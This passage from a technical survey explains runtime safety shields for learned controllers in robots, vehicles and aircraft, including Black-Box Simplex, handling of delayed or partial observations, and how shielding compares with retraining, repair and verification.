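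A check against measurements needs only the state before a command, the command that the actuators received and the state that followed. If

$$s_{t+1} \notin \mathrm{Post}(s_t, c_t)$$

then, assuming the sensors are right, the model has left out something that can happen. For the vehicle at (3,3), the model predicts (1,2) after a brake command. A measurement of (0,3) exposes the error, but only when the crash has become unavoidable. With a reserve for one failure, the vehicle could be no closer than (6,3) when the brakes first failed. The next measurement would be (3,3), from which the vehicle can still stop if the brakes work again.

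A long series of correct predictions is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model fits the conditions the machine has encountered, and a machine in ordinary use may go months without braking at full force. An integrator can test such conditions deliberately, for example by braking at full force on an empty track after each service.

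## Running a shield beside a controller that may fail

The invariant proof assumes that the shield receives a command at every step and has time to check it. In practice, controllers answer late or crash, and sensors may show only part of the state. The shield needs rules for these cases that work without information about the controller's internals.

### One cycle of operation

The shield repeats five operations at a fixed interval $\Delta t$:

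1. It reads the state from the sensors.
2. It receives the controller's command, or notes that no command has arrived by the deadline.
3. It uses the environment model to predict every state the command could lead to.
4. It checks that all of these states lie in the invariant set.
5. It passes the command to the actuators or replaces it with the fallback policy's command.

All five must fit into the interval, even on the slowest occasion. The controller's deadline is therefore whatever remains after the shield's own work:

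$$t_{\text{controller}} \le \Delta t - t_{\text{read}} - t_{\text{check}}$$

If the cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, and reading takes at most 5 and checking at most 10, the controller has 35 milliseconds to answer. The machine keeps moving in the meantime. Some Simplex systems check only the current state, without predicting the next one. Their designers usually allow for the movement by shrinking the set of recoverable states by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes. For the position of a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second, a 50-millisecond step gives a margin of 1 metre.

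A shield can run faster than the controller it checks. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, shielded a robot arm that worked close to people. The arm's policy issues a batch of future movements about every 200 milliseconds, and the arm carries out six of them, at 33 milliseconds each, before it requests the next batch. The shield runs 1,000 times a second, so it checks each batch about 200 times against the latest measured positions of nearby objects. Each check covers the next piece of the planned movement followed by a complete stop. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed. One check took 0.2 milliseconds on average, a fifth of the time available.

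### Late answers, silence and crashes

The simplest rule treats a missing command as an unsafe one. If no command arrives by the deadline, the shield sends the fallback command $b(s)$, which exists for every state in the invariant set, so the guarantee holds even if the controller never responds again. If the controller of the vehicle approaching the wall crashes at (4,2), the shield brakes to (3,1) and then to (3,0), where the vehicle is stopped. Actuators that hold the last command they received would be dangerous here, because if that command was +1, the vehicle would go to (1,3) and then hit the wall.

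The shield must check a late command against the current state, because the controller chose it for an earlier one. Suppose every command arrives one step late. The +1 that the controller chose at (6,1), where it was safe, then reaches the shield at (4,2), where it is unsafe.

Some controllers act at irregular times, so a delay is not always a fault. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) construct shields for timing rules in *It's Time to Play Safe*. In their example, a light must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 time units. A controller that has not switched the light off after 4 units has broken no rule. The shield waits until any further delay would cause a violation, and then it may switch the light off itself. The shield cannot detect whether the controller was just about to act, so it might override one that was.

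The shield can also run out of time, for example when a check involves a long simulation. It then needs an answer it prepared earlier.

### The Black-Box Simplex architecture

The original Simplex architecture relies on a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe both the backup controller and the module that switches to it as pre-certified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with a second approach, which doesn't require a verified backup controller and can still give formal guarantees.

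Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under software control.) Their architecture has three components. The advanced controller does the main job and could be a vendor's closed product. A lookahead controller proposes backup plans. A decision module checks the plans and always keeps one in storage. Only the decision module has to be correct. Each step proceeds as follows:

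1. The advanced controller reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The lookahead controller extends this command into a sequence, adding further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the sequence. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored sequence stays.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the actuators and deletes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it at every later step.

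A sequence $c_0, \dots, c_{k-1}$ is permanently safe from a state $s_0$ if the system remains safe while carrying it out and then repeating the last command forever. With $F$ as the environment model and $D$ as the set of possible disturbances,

$$s_{j+1} = F(s_j, c_j, w_j), \qquad c_j = c_{k-1} \text{ for } j \ge k$$

and every $s_j$ must be safe for every choice of disturbances $w_j$ in $D$. No computer can simulate forever, so the sequence has to end in a situation that is known to stay safe. A car can stop at the side of the road and a drone can land. Aircraft can fly in circles that do not intersect.

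For the vehicle approaching the wall, the lookahead controller can add braking after each command. The stored sequence starts as a single −1, which keeps the vehicle at rest. The table shows the hasty policy, which commands +1 at every step until it crashes.

| State | Proposed sequence | Predicted outcome | Decision module |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,0) | +1, then −1 repeatedly | Stops at a gap of 6 | Accepts, sends +1 |
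| (6,1) | +1, then −1 repeatedly | Stops at a gap of 3 | Accepts, sends +1 |
| (4,2) | +1, then −1 repeatedly | Hits the wall | Rejects, sends the stored −1 |
| (3,1) | None, because the controller has crashed | – | Sends the stored −1 |

The vehicle ends stationary at (3,0). If the lookahead controller were faulty and extended the first command with more acceleration, the decision module would reject the sequence and the vehicle would stay where it was, an unnecessary but safe override.

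The same procedure handles timing failures. Mehmood and colleagues suggest one time limit for the two controllers and another for the decision module's check. If either expires, the stored sequence continues, and the advanced controller can regain control as soon as a later check succeeds. They also suggest running the controllers on separate hardware from the decision module, so that a controller crash cannot take down the module's operating system.

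### Why two untrusted controllers are safe together

The proof shows by induction that, at every step, the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. This is true at the start by assumption. At each step, the decision module either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with one that has passed the check, so the sequence is still permanently safe. The module then sends the first command. Whatever disturbance occurs, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the state that follows, so the claim holds at the next step. A permanently safe sequence exists only from a safe state, so the system is safe at every step.

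Like the general invariant proof, this argument requires no assumptions about how the controllers choose their commands. The decision module needs less computation, however, because it checks one sequence from one state instead of finding an invariant set that covers all relevant states in advance. This check can be feasible for systems with hundreds of variables.

The drawback of a fixed sequence of commands is that it does not react to disturbances. The range of states it could lead to widens with every predicted step, so the decision module may reject a plan that would have been safe with small corrections.

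Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a decision module that rejects everything is safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives three conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control:

- Every command it issues is recoverable, meaning that some sequence of further commands would keep the system safe permanently, whatever the disturbance.
- The lookahead controller finds a permanently safe sequence that begins with the proposed command whenever one exists.
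- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Few real systems will meet the last two conditions exactly, but the theorem is useful for diagnosing overrides. Each override has at least one of three causes: a dangerous command, a poor backup plan or an overcautious check. An integrator can work on the backup plans and the check without changing the vendor's controller.

### Tests with robots and aircraft

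The first case study simulated robots that start at rest on a circle with a radius of 10 units, each with a target on the opposite side. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 units. Both controllers search for good accelerations over the next ten steps of 0.3 seconds, and Mehmood and colleagues made them unreliable by cutting the search short. With seven robots, the lookahead controller proposed paths that crossed at step 11. The decision module rejected them and brought the robots to safety with the stored sequence. With 12 robots, it rejected ten proposals, and all 12 robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

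Checking took little time. For the seven robots, which together have 28 state variables, a laptop computed all the states that sensor errors could lead to in about 1.5 milliseconds. With random disturbances at every step, it needed about 2 milliseconds, less than 1% of the length of a step.

One part of the robots' check is too weak as described. To establish that a sequence is safe forever, the decision module tests whether the robots' straight-line paths after the last command cross. Two robots moving in opposite directions on parallel lines half a unit apart would pass this test but come well within 1.7 units of each other. The safety theorem applies only if the decision module is correct, so a gap like this would void the guarantee.

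The aircraft study uses a sounder test, which requires the distance between every pair to be growing at the end. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, with relative position $p$ and relative velocity $v$, the square of their distance is

$$|p + vt|^2 = |p|^2 + 2t\,(p \cdot v) + t^2 |v|^2$$

This curve bends upwards, so once the distance starts to grow, it never shrinks again.

In this study, simulated F-16 aircraft fly towards the centre of a circle from all sides, and the advanced controller sends each one straight across. The lookahead controller uses neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft. The system makes a new decision every two seconds. Aviation rules count a horizontal separation below 500 feet as a near mid-air collision, and the decision module required 1,500 feet.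 The table compares the aircraft's closest approach with the neural networks alone and under Black-Box Simplex.

| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were both safe, but the networks forced long detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes only as much as needed to meet the separation limit. With seven aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft come within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex avoided collisions when the required separation was 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet, and switching between these requirements meant changing one number in the decision module.

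The computing times are less convincing for large groups. The simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. The 15 aircraft took almost a minute to reach the centre of their circle. Simulating a minute of flight for all of them, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, which is eight times the interval between decisions. With a processor core for each aircraft, it would take just over one second. The study also simulated the aircraft without disturbances, so a single predicted flight was enough to check each sequence.

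### Old and incomplete observations

A delayed reading does no harm if the model predicts each step exactly, because the shield can calculate the present state from the reading and the commands it has sent since. Disturbances make the present state uncertain. On the wet floor from the previous section, the vehicle may slide one unit too far in each step, and it needs a gap of 5 at speed 3. Suppose the latest reading is one step old and shows a gap of 11 at speed 2, and the shield has since sent the command 0. The gap is now 9 or 8. Accelerating to speed 3 leaves a gap of at least 5 from 9, but may leave only 4 from 8, so the shield has to block a command that it would have allowed with a current reading of 9.

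*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives a method for computing shields that remain safe when observations are delayed. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the method adds the worst-case delay to the game between controller and environment, and tests in the driving simulator Carla covered collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections.

A related problem arises when sensors are current but do not reveal the whole state. The shield can then keep a list of all states that fit the history of observations and commands. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, update this list, $B$, after each command $c$ and observation $z$:

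$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, c) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}$$

where $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. The shield passes a command only if it is safe in every state on the list. The method needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their exact probabilities.

The history can prevent unnecessary overrides. Suppose the vehicle is on a dry floor and its gap sensor may be wrong by one unit. A reading of 3 at speed 2 means a gap of 2, 3 or 4. If the gap is 2, the command 0 leads to (0,2), from which the vehicle cannot stop, so a shield that uses only this reading blocks the command. But if the history shows that the gap was 5 or 6 one step earlier, and the vehicle has since moved 2 units, the gap must now be 3 or 4, so the command is safe and the shield can pass it.

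Computing such a shield takes a lot of computation because it has to cover sets of states instead of single states, and $n$ states form $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets. Carr and colleagues report that the standard method took 6,314 seconds on a maze with 257 states and timed out on one with 401. Their own method, which divides the environment into overlapping parts and computes a shield for each, took 1,605 seconds on the larger maze.

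This approach cannot resolve some uncertainty, because one command may not suit every state on the list. For example, if an aircraft could be on either side of the centreline, no single steering command is right for both positions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested shields on a runway-steering task in which a learned perception model often confuses neighbouring positions. A shield that used only the latest observation could reduce failures only by blocking almost every action. The best of the shields that used the history still failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5%.

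### Controllers that read camera images

When a policy reads camera images, the shield can use its own sensors or software to get the few quantities it needs, such as the distance to an obstacle. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) shielded robot arms whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A separate neural network finds the obstacle in the image, and a depth camera measures its position. The shield represents the obstacle and the robot's hand as ellipsoids and uses a barrier function to keep them apart.

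The arms had no collisions in the shielded tests, but the mathematical guarantee covers only obstacles that have been modeled as ellipsoids. If the detector misses an object, the shield has no constraint to keep the hand away from it. The integrator now has to trust the detector's network instead of the vendor's, but the detector's task is much narrower and easier to test.

### Switching back and forth

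Repeated overrides, like those of the hasty policy in the wall example, can wear out machinery and make passengers uncomfortable. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing the two controllers' commands with changing weights instead of switching between them. But a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe, so the shield has to check the mixture too.

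Another remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum period after each override. This cannot endanger the system if the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely, but the better controller then runs less of the time.

When a product has several layers, more than one may need to switch to its fallback at the same time. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover that returns to its last charging station when its battery runs low. The mission-planning fallback chooses the station, assuming that the return journey will use no more energy than the outward one. Only the navigation fallback guarantees this, so when one component switches, the other must switch too.

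### Controllers that remember

Many controllers have a memory, and an override can leave it out of step with what actually happened. A common example is an integral term, which adds up past errors to correct persistent ones. Suppose a warehouse robot has a target speed of 5 metres per second. With $v_t$ as its speed and $e_t = 5 - v_t$ as the error, its controller commands an acceleration once a second:

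$$c_t = 0.5\,e_t + I_t, \qquad I_{t+1} = I_t + 0.1\,e_t$$

For ten seconds, the robot travels at 3 metres per second behind a slower-accelerating cart while the shield replaces every command with zero acceleration. The controller receives no signal that its commands are being replaced. It measures an error of 2 each second, so its integral term grows from 0 to 2. When the cart turns out of the robot's path and the overrides end, the controller commands an acceleration of 3 instead of 1. The table compares the robot's speed with its speed if the integral term had stayed at 0.

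| Seconds after the last override | Speed with the accumulated term | Speed if the term had stayed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |

The robot exceeds its target speed by 3.6 metres per second instead of about 0.5. The shield would still intervene if the excess became dangerous, so the safety guarantee holds, but one override has made others more likely.

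Control engineers have long known how to avoid this if they can change the controller. In *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025), the controller that takes over starts with a memory that matches the actual past inputs and outputs as closely as possible. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) uses controllers that output only the change in the command, which a shared component adds to the previous command. If that component stores the command the actuators actually received, the warehouse robot's first acceleration after the overrides is 0.2. A closed product allows either method only if the vendor provides a suitable interface.

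A shield can try to infer the controller's memory from its outputs. After an error, the timed shields of Bloem and colleagues keep a set of hypotheses about the controller's internal state and discard those that conflict with what it does next. When the remaining hypotheses agree with each other and with the shield, the shield hands back control. The guarantee of recovery assumes a single temporary error of a kind the designer has foreseen. The number of hypotheses can grow exponentially, and for some controllers no shield can guarantee recovery.

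### Overrides that lead to unfamiliar states

An override can worsen the performance of even a policy without memory, because the replacement command may take the system into states that were not in the policy's training data. Huang and colleagues measured this with two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which had learned two tasks from human demonstrations of the direct route. In the tests, an obstacle blocked that route. The table shows how often each policy completed its task in 20 attempts.

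| Task | Policy | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge in a basket | π0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Put a sponge in a basket | GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% |
| Close a drawer | π0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| Close a drawer | GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% |

The shield increased the number of safe successes, because every unshielded attempt involved a collision, even when it succeeded. But π0.5 almost never completed a task after the shield had pushed the arm off the familiar route. Huang and colleagues solved much of this problem by training on more varied demonstrations, which a buyer of a closed controller cannot do.

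The shield can reduce the problem by choosing replacement actions that keep the system in states like those the controller was trained on. Römer and colleagues' shield changes a robot arm's speed but not its path, so the arm slows down or waits until the person has moved away. In a task where the arm sorted blocks beside a person, the controller succeeded in 80% of attempts with this shield and in 43% with a barrier-function shield that pushed the arm off its path. Without any shield, it succeeded in 77% of attempts but broke the safety rules in every attempt.

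This method works best with obstacles that move. If a box blocks the route permanently, the arm will wait forever. The policy must also work normally when the arm is slow or stationary. Römer and colleagues achieved this by leaving velocity out of the policy's inputs. In a finished product, the vendor would already have decided whether to include it.

A shield that looks several steps ahead can search for a way around a permanent obstacle. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* intervenes as soon as it predicts that the policy will choose an unsafe command within the next $N$ steps. It then simulates different routes with the shield active and picks the command with the highest predicted reward. In a grid where new obstacles blocked the learned route, a shield that simply stopped the agent left it stuck forever. With $N = 1$, the predictive shield reached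 the goal by a path that was on average 6% longer than the shortest one. Looking further ahead took more time, with each step taking 1.15 seconds for $N = 1$ and 1.76 seconds for $N = 2$. In a second grid, where a closed gate soon opened, the simple shield did slightly better because waiting was the best choice.

This shield starts from the policy's own table of expected reward for each command in each state, which a closed controller does not normally expose. With query access, an integrator could get some of the same benefit by simulating the controller and shield together from each safe replacement and choosing the one that leads to the fewest further overrides. With only stream access, the shield cannot test what the controller would do next, so it has to plan the sequence of replacement commands itself, as the lookahead controller does in Black-Box Simplex.

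## What retraining and access to the weights would add

A shield keeps a policy's mistakes from reaching the actuators, but the policy still makes them. An engineer with the weights could try to remove the mistakes, or prove that the policy makes none in some situations. The table compares the main alternatives with a shield based on an invariant set.

| Approach | Access to the policy | What else it requires | Assurance of safety |
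|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Stream | Environment model | Proof for any policy, given the model |
| Retraining with safety constraints | Weight | Training environment and reward | Good average behaviour, no proof |
| Constrained output layer | Weight | A formula for the safe commands, and retraining | Proof, if the formula is right |
| Repair of selected weights | Weight | A list of faulty states | Correct commands in the listed states |
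| Formal verification | Weight | A precise property to check | Proof or a counterexample, but no correction |
| Simpler controller learned from outputs | Stream or query | Environment model | Proof, given the model |

Reading the weights is not always enough. Retraining and repair also require permission to install the changed network, which a vendor may refuse.

### Changing the policy

Retraining with safety constraints adds a limit to the usual training goal. With $R$ as the total reward and $\ell$ as a cost that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

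$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \ell(s_t,c_t)\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted average number of violations per run. The limit applies only to an average. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such methods heuristic, since none guarantees correct behaviour for every input.

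Their own experiment used a standard training algorithm, not a constrained one, but it shows that an agent can do well in tests and still be unsafe. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, the five best agents reached their targets in 91% to 97% of cases and had no collisions in 100 trials. But for each of the five, a verification program found inputs that would make it steer into a wall. None of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe for all inputs.

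At least some of the faults the verifier found were real, though a verifier may also find faults in states the agent would never reach. In a separate test without a shield, the five agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are rates per trial, an agent with a rate of 0.33% has a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

A second approach builds the limit into the network's last layer, so that the network cannot output a forbidden command. Take the vehicle from the barrier-function example, whose brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared. If $u_{\max}(s)$ is the highest acceleration that the barrier function permits, and the earlier layers compute a number $z$, the last layer can output

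$$u = -5 + \frac{u_{\max}(s) + 5}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which always lies between full braking and the limit. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 15 metres, the limit is −2.5, and $z = 0$ gives −3.75. The layer uses the same barrier function as a shield would, and therefore the same environment model. Its advantage is that the limit applies during training, so the network can learn to perform well under it. Shi and colleagues list several methods of constraining a network's outputs or activations, and note that they assume the network can be retrained and its parameters are accessible. Without retraining, a layer that only corrected unsafe commands would be an ordinary post-shield.

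Repair is more selective. The engineer looks for the smallest change to a few weights that corrects the command in a known faulty state. Suppose the last layer of a drone's network computes the rate of climb as

$$u = 2a - 2b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are signals from the layer before. Under a ceiling, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, so the network commands a climb of 1 when the drone must not climb at all. The smallest change to the two weights that brings this command down to 0 gives

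$$u = 1.2a - 2.4b$$

Over rising ground, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and the drone must climb at a rate of at least 1.5. The original network commanded 2, which was safe, but the repaired one commands 1.2, and the drone hits the slope. The engineer could have included this second state in the repair, but only if they knew it mattered. A shield would have replaced the command under the ceiling and left the command over the slope unchanged.

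### What makes retraining prohibitive

Shi and colleagues say that retraining can be prohibitively expensive, but give no figures. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues do not support the claim for small controllers. Each of their 15 networks took less than 20 minutes to train on a desktop computer, and for three of them, building the shield took longer than training the network. The pendulum's shield took 1,107 seconds, compared with 962 seconds for its network. Training times for such small networks do not show how long it would take to retrain a network that steers a robot arm from camera images. They also leave out the time engineers spend adjusting the reward, the training settings and sometimes the network's structure.

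The lack of a simulator can be a greater obstacle to retraining than the computation required. Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, trained a network to drive a simulated taxi around a small grid and collect passengers, using 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. At one step per second, the same training on a real vehicle would take 23 days of continuous driving and involve collisions as the network learned by trial and error. A buyer may also lack the vendor's reward function and training data. Retraining with a different reward could then make the policy safer in one respect while eroding skills that the new reward does not cover.

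Changing the weights can also invalidate evidence about the controller. Engineers tested the old network, and even a small change in weights can alter commands in states unrelated to the original fault, as it did for the drone. If a certificate covers a particular version, the new version may need its own certificate. Adding a shield changes the overall system too, so the integrator still has to assess the combination, but the controller remains the version that the vendor tested.

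### New requirements for an old policy

A buyer may want to use a controller under stricter rules than the vendor had in mind. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a pendulum that originally had to stay within 90 degrees of upright. Under that rule, the shield never had to intervene in their simulations. They then reduced the limits to 30 degrees for angle and 30 degrees per second for angular velocity, as might be appropriate for a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances a standing rider.

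They kept the old network and built a new shield for the new limits. Without the shield, the pendulum broke the limits in 41 of 1,000 runs. The shield prevented every failure by overriding the network in 414 of 5 million decisions, or about one in 12,000. It intervened so rarely because the old network was already nearly good enough for the stricter task.

Four further tests changed the environment or added an obstacle to the task. The networks were larger and took at least 1,500 seconds to train. The table shows failures per 1,000 runs without the new shield and the number of overrides with it.

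| Change | Failures without shield | Overrides | Time to build new shield | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s | 2.9% |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s | 8.1% |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s | 6.5% |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s | 8.4% |

The new shields prevented these failures too. Building one took 16% to 39% of the minimum training time, which saved at least 15 to 21 minutes of computing. Zhu and colleagues did not retrain the networks for the new conditions, so the comparison assumes that retraining would take about as long as the original training. It could take less if it started from the old weights.

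Adding the obstacle required far more intervention from the shield than the other changes did. The shield overrode about 2% of the car's commands, which is more than 500 overrides for every failure it prevented. A network trained without an obstacle has not learned to steer around one, so the shield may have to correct it repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues report that the car avoided collisions, but they don't report how well it drove.

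All these tests assume that someone updates the shield's environment model to match the change.

### Proving that a region needs no shield

Weight access allows an engineer to prove statements about every input in a region, which could number in the billions or be infinite. A verifier takes a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ that describes bad outputs, and searches for a counterexample:

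$$\text{is there an } x \text{ such that } P(x) \text{ and } Q(N(x))\text{?}$$

If no counterexample exists, the network behaves correctly throughout the region that $P$ describes. The verifier needs the weights because it writes each neuron's calculation as an equation. Many networks use neurons that output the larger of zero and their input. A network with 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers rule out many of these at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

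Verifying a network over an unlimited number of steps is harder still. Zhu and colleagues found in 2019 that the verifiers of the time were ineffective for this with complex dynamics. But with an invariant set $W$, one step is enough. The shield can safely stay off in a region $G$ of $W$ if

$$\mathrm{Post}(s,\pi(s)) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } s \in G$$

If a verifier could prove this for the whole of $W$, the controller would need no shield at all.

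The vehicle approaching the wall shows how knowing the policy can make some checks unnecessary. When the gap is 6 or more, all three commands lead to states in $W$, so the shield can skip its check for any policy. At a gap of 2 and a speed of 1, accelerating is unsafe, so a shield for an unknown policy has to check the command. But the cautious policy never accelerates there, and someone who has proved this can switch the check off. An integrator could prove it by querying the policy in each of these few states, but if the states were continuous, only an analysis of the network could cover them all.

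Corsi and colleagues use this idea to reduce the cost of running a shield. Their method has these steps:

1. A sampling program divides the input space into regions and estimates which ones are safe, splitting doubtful regions further.
2. A verifier checks the regions that appear safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones, so that the running system can quickly tell whether it is in one. For the simpler task, there were about 60,000 regions before merging.
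4. While the system runs, the shield is active only in the merged regions.

Merging may absorb some safe regions, which adds time but does not reduce safety. The table gives averages for five policies on each task. The overhead is relative to an episode without the shield.

| Task | Overhead, shield always on | Overhead, shield on where needed | Share of steps with shield active |
|---|---|---|---|
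| Particle World, a simple two-dimensional world | 35.1× | 15.2× | 35% |
| Mapless Navigation, a robot in an unknown arena | 4.6× | 2.4× | 24% |

For three of the robot's five policies, the shield was active in less than 4% of steps, and for the other two, in more than half. Preparing the map of safe regions took much longer than building the shield. For the simpler task, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computer cluster, while building the shield took less than three seconds.

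These savings are large because the shields took a lot of computation, with 1,000 logical formulas for each task. For most of Zhu and colleagues' systems, an always-active shield added less than 10% to the running time, so there was little to save. Reducing the average running time also does not help a machine meet a strict deadline, because the shield still runs in full on the slowest steps. The map is valid only for the network that the verifier analysed, so after an update the integrator would have to repeat the verification or leave the shield on everywhere.

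For the robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step to save time and relied on sampling. An integrator with only query access could therefore have achieved the same speed-up, though without the proof.

### Finding out why a policy fails

A shield's log records when the policy issued an unsafe command, but not why. Knowing the cause would help an integrator judge whether the fault will recur, and whether the policy has other faults that the safety specification does not cover.

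Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system miss too much. Access to its internals lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the system more thoroughly and test how it behaves after further training. They also recommend access to information outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

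The advantage of having the weights grows with the number of inputs to the controller. An auditor with the weights can calculate in one backward pass through the network how a small change to each input would affect the command, and use the result to search for inputs that lead to an unsafe command. An auditor limited to queries needs about one query per input to estimate the same effects. That means about two queries for a pendulum with two state variables, but about 120,000 for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, and the auditor has to repeat the estimate at every step of the search.

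Verification found faults that testing had missed in agents with no collisions in 100 trials, which supports the case for deeper access. But researchers can sometimes find such faults without the weights. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recorded the states their taxi network encountered and the commands it issued, then fitted a small set of decision trees to the record. They used a solver to search for runs in which the trees produced behavior of interest, and checked each result against the original network.

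The search found a run in which the taxi hit a wall, and another in which it circled forever without collecting anyone. Numerous simulations had produced neither failure. In a larger test, 77% to 90% of the runs found with the trees also occurred with the network, and each took less than half a second to find. Given the network itself, with its 300 hidden neurons, the solver could not find a run of even two steps within 20 minutes. The search also collected 1,200 examples, which were used to build a single tree that describes which passenger the taxi tends to collect first and is small enough for a person to read.

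The trees can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because even if the solver finds no crash, the network may still crash in a state where the trees imitate it badly. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore holds for an audit meant to certify that a fault is absent. It is weaker against shielding, because a shield's guarantee does not depend on an audit finding every fault. An auditor may also not need to give the weights to the buyer. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let outsiders examine a system without exposing the developer's secrets.

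### Obstacles that were absent from training

*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* also contains an objection to shields. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the taxi on a grid with a wall that had not been there in training. The network kept proposing moves into the wall, the shield replaced them with arbitrary permitted moves, and the taxi got stuck. The researchers conclude that crossing such an obstacle is "inherently impossible" for a controller with a shield.

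Their own controller did get past the wall. They built it by treating the task as a game against the environment. The controller must obey the safety rules whatever happens, and it scores a point each time it chooses the command the decision trees suggest. The synthesis software looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed score. Such a strategy can score more by moving to areas where it can follow the trees. These areas are often near passengers, so the taxi went around the wall.

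The result is a single demonstration, and "inherently" is too strong. The word fits a shield that picks its replacement command without looking ahead. But the predictive shield in the previous section simulated several routes and found its way around new obstacles, and a lookahead controller in the Black-Box Simplex architecture could do the same. In those designs the skill comes from the planner inside the shield, whereas retraining would give it to the policy itself. The more often the policy proposes the wrong move, the more of the task the planner has to do, until the integrator has in effect built a second controller.

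The controller that crossed the wall needed even less access to the network than VRL's shields do, because its trees came from a record of ordinary operation. It also runs without the network, so it needs less computing power on a small device, but it performs somewhat worse. In a taxi task, the network collected an average of 159 passengers in 1,000 steps, and a decision tree fitted to it collected 147. The taxi was then required to visit a petrol station every 30 steps, a rule the network had never had to follow. The controller built from the tree obeyed the rule and collected 122 passengers. One built from a five-tree forest collected only 96, although the forest by itself had imitated the network better than the single tree.

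### When a shield is the only option

Shi and colleagues call a shield "often the only viable option" after ruling out methods that change the policy. This leaves out the option of replacing the policy with a simpler controller, which their own measurements suggest would sometimes be reasonable. Used alone, their verified linear policies took only about 6% more steps to settle than the shielded networks. An integrator who replaced the networks with these policies would have lost little speed and would no longer have had to run a neural network or tune a threshold.

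In Zhu and colleagues' results, the simple program on its own took longer to settle than the shielded network, and the gap depended on the task. For an electric motor, the program took 12.2 steps, compared with 11.9 for the shielded network. For cooling a data centre, it took 40.1 steps instead of 14.6, and for the self-driving car the gap was wider still. Settling time is also a narrow measure. The case for keeping a closed neural controller is strongest where no simple program can do the job. For example, a linear formula can balance a pendulum, but it cannot sort blocks according to a written instruction and a camera image.

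The claim therefore holds for an integrator when four conditions are met. The vendor will not release the weights or retrain the policy, or either would cost too much. The policy is much better at the task than any controller the integrator could build and prove safe. It already performs well under the required rules, so the shield rarely overrides it, as was the case for the pendulum with stricter limits. Finally, the integrator has an environment model good enough to build a shield.

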